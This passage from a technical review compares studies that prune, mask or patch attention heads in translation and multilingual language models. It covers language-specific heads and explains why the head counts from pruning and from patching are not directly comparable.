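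Single heads are also harder to remove from many newer language models, where several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) therefore removes a set of keys and values together with all the heads that use it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in groups of four, so this method can choose among only 256 groups, and keeping one useful head means keeping the other three in its group. The paper's pruning percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019, when each head had its own keys and values.

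### Heads for particular languages

Kim and colleagues studied a model that translates from French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They ranked its heads by removing them one at a time. At each step, they tested the model without each remaining head in turn, then removed the head whose absence did the least harm. Ranking the 96 encoder heads this way takes 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 4,656 evaluations per language pair, but it accounts for heads that become important only after others are removed.

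The most important heads were very similar for all five source languages, with a few exceptions. One cross-attention head ranked as least important for Korean but fairly important for the other four languages. Masking it alone raised the Korean score by 0.03 BLEU and lowered other scores by up to 0.5. One encoder head was very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish. When Kim and colleagues pruned the model, using rankings made for one language pair did not give significantly better results than using a single ranking made for all pairs.

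Studies of multilingual language models also find many shared heads, but more specialisation. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, between 42% and 58% of the heads that retrieve text were active in all five languages tested, while 12% to 26% were active in only one. A small Phi model had the lowest proportion of shared heads, and many of its specialised heads were active only in English.

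*Focusing on Language* provides causal evidence. Its score for each head is similar to the gradient score from 2019, but counts only examples where strengthening the head would lower the loss. The researchers switched off the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding the heads that all languages shared. In Aya-23-8B, this raised perplexity on Chinese text from 8.7 to 14.1, while switching off random heads raised it to only 8.9. Performance on almost every language fell most when that language's own heads were switched off. Switching off the shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B, where they made up about 5% of the total, lowered the average score for summaries from 66.3 to 49.6.

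Some of the language-specific heads affect which language the model writes in. Mistral-7B often summarised non-English articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Switching off 5% of its heads, chosen for their importance to English, raised that share to 100%.

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) reports heads that affect only English or only Hindi, but this evidence is much weaker. Naufil masked 384 heads one at a time in a compressed version of Aya-23-8B and tested the model each time on 500 questions per language, without a significance test. With so many comparisons, some heads would seem to affect only one language by chance.

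The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Kim and colleagues' model always translates into English. Heads that help produce English would matter equally for all five of its language pairs, so they would appear to be shared. Differences between models may also depend most on the target language. When Brinton and colleagues compared average BLEU scores in Llama-3.1-8B, the variance between target languages was 9.3 times that between source languages, though they caution that BLEU itself could cause some of this difference. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment on a model that translates from English into many languages would make the comparison fairer.

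### Why the head counts can't be ranked

Voita and colleagues found that 10 of 48 encoder heads, or 21%, were enough for translation after further training. Lasnier and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of a language model's heads had a clearly large effect when patched. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that translation is concentrated in far fewer heads in the newer models.

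| | Pruning with further training | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers change | many heads at once, while the remaining weights adapt | one head's output, with all weights fixed |
| What they compare | BLEU before and after pruning | the prediction of one token under two prompts |
| What the count means | the size of one set of heads that is enough | the number of heads with a large individual effect |
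| Heads that do the same work under both prompts | remain if the model needs them | score close to zero |
| Duplicate heads | one copy can be enough | every copy can score highly |

Patching can find fewer important heads than pruning has to keep, or more, even in the same model. Suppose a model has 100 heads, of which one signals the target language and 40 others do necessary work that is the same under both prompts. Patching finds one important head, but pruning has to keep 41. Suppose instead that five heads each signal the target language, any one of them is enough, and the model needs no other heads. Patching each of the five into a corrupted run finds five important heads, but pruning can keep just one.

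The 21% also covers only the encoder, so the whole model still had 106 of its 144 heads. When every head had a gate, the news model kept 75 heads, or 52%, with no loss of BLEU. How many heads suffice also depends on how large a loss is acceptable.

Nam and colleagues compared gates with patching in the same language model, using the six word tasks described above. Heads that stood out in patching tended to have high gate scores in at least one of ten runs, but heads with high gate scores stood out less reliably in patching. Nam and colleagues suggest that patching misses many heads that help with a task but rarely picks out one that doesn't. They kept the model's weights fixed, so we can't tell from this comparison how many heads would be enough after retraining.

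A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to both architectures. Researchers could train gates on a decoder-only model while it translates, let its other weights adapt, and report the BLEU score for each number of remaining heads. They could also patch the heads of a multilingual encoder-decoder model, using a different language tag for the corrupted input. The models would need to be similar in size and training data, because otherwise a difference in the counts could just reflect how many spare heads each model had.
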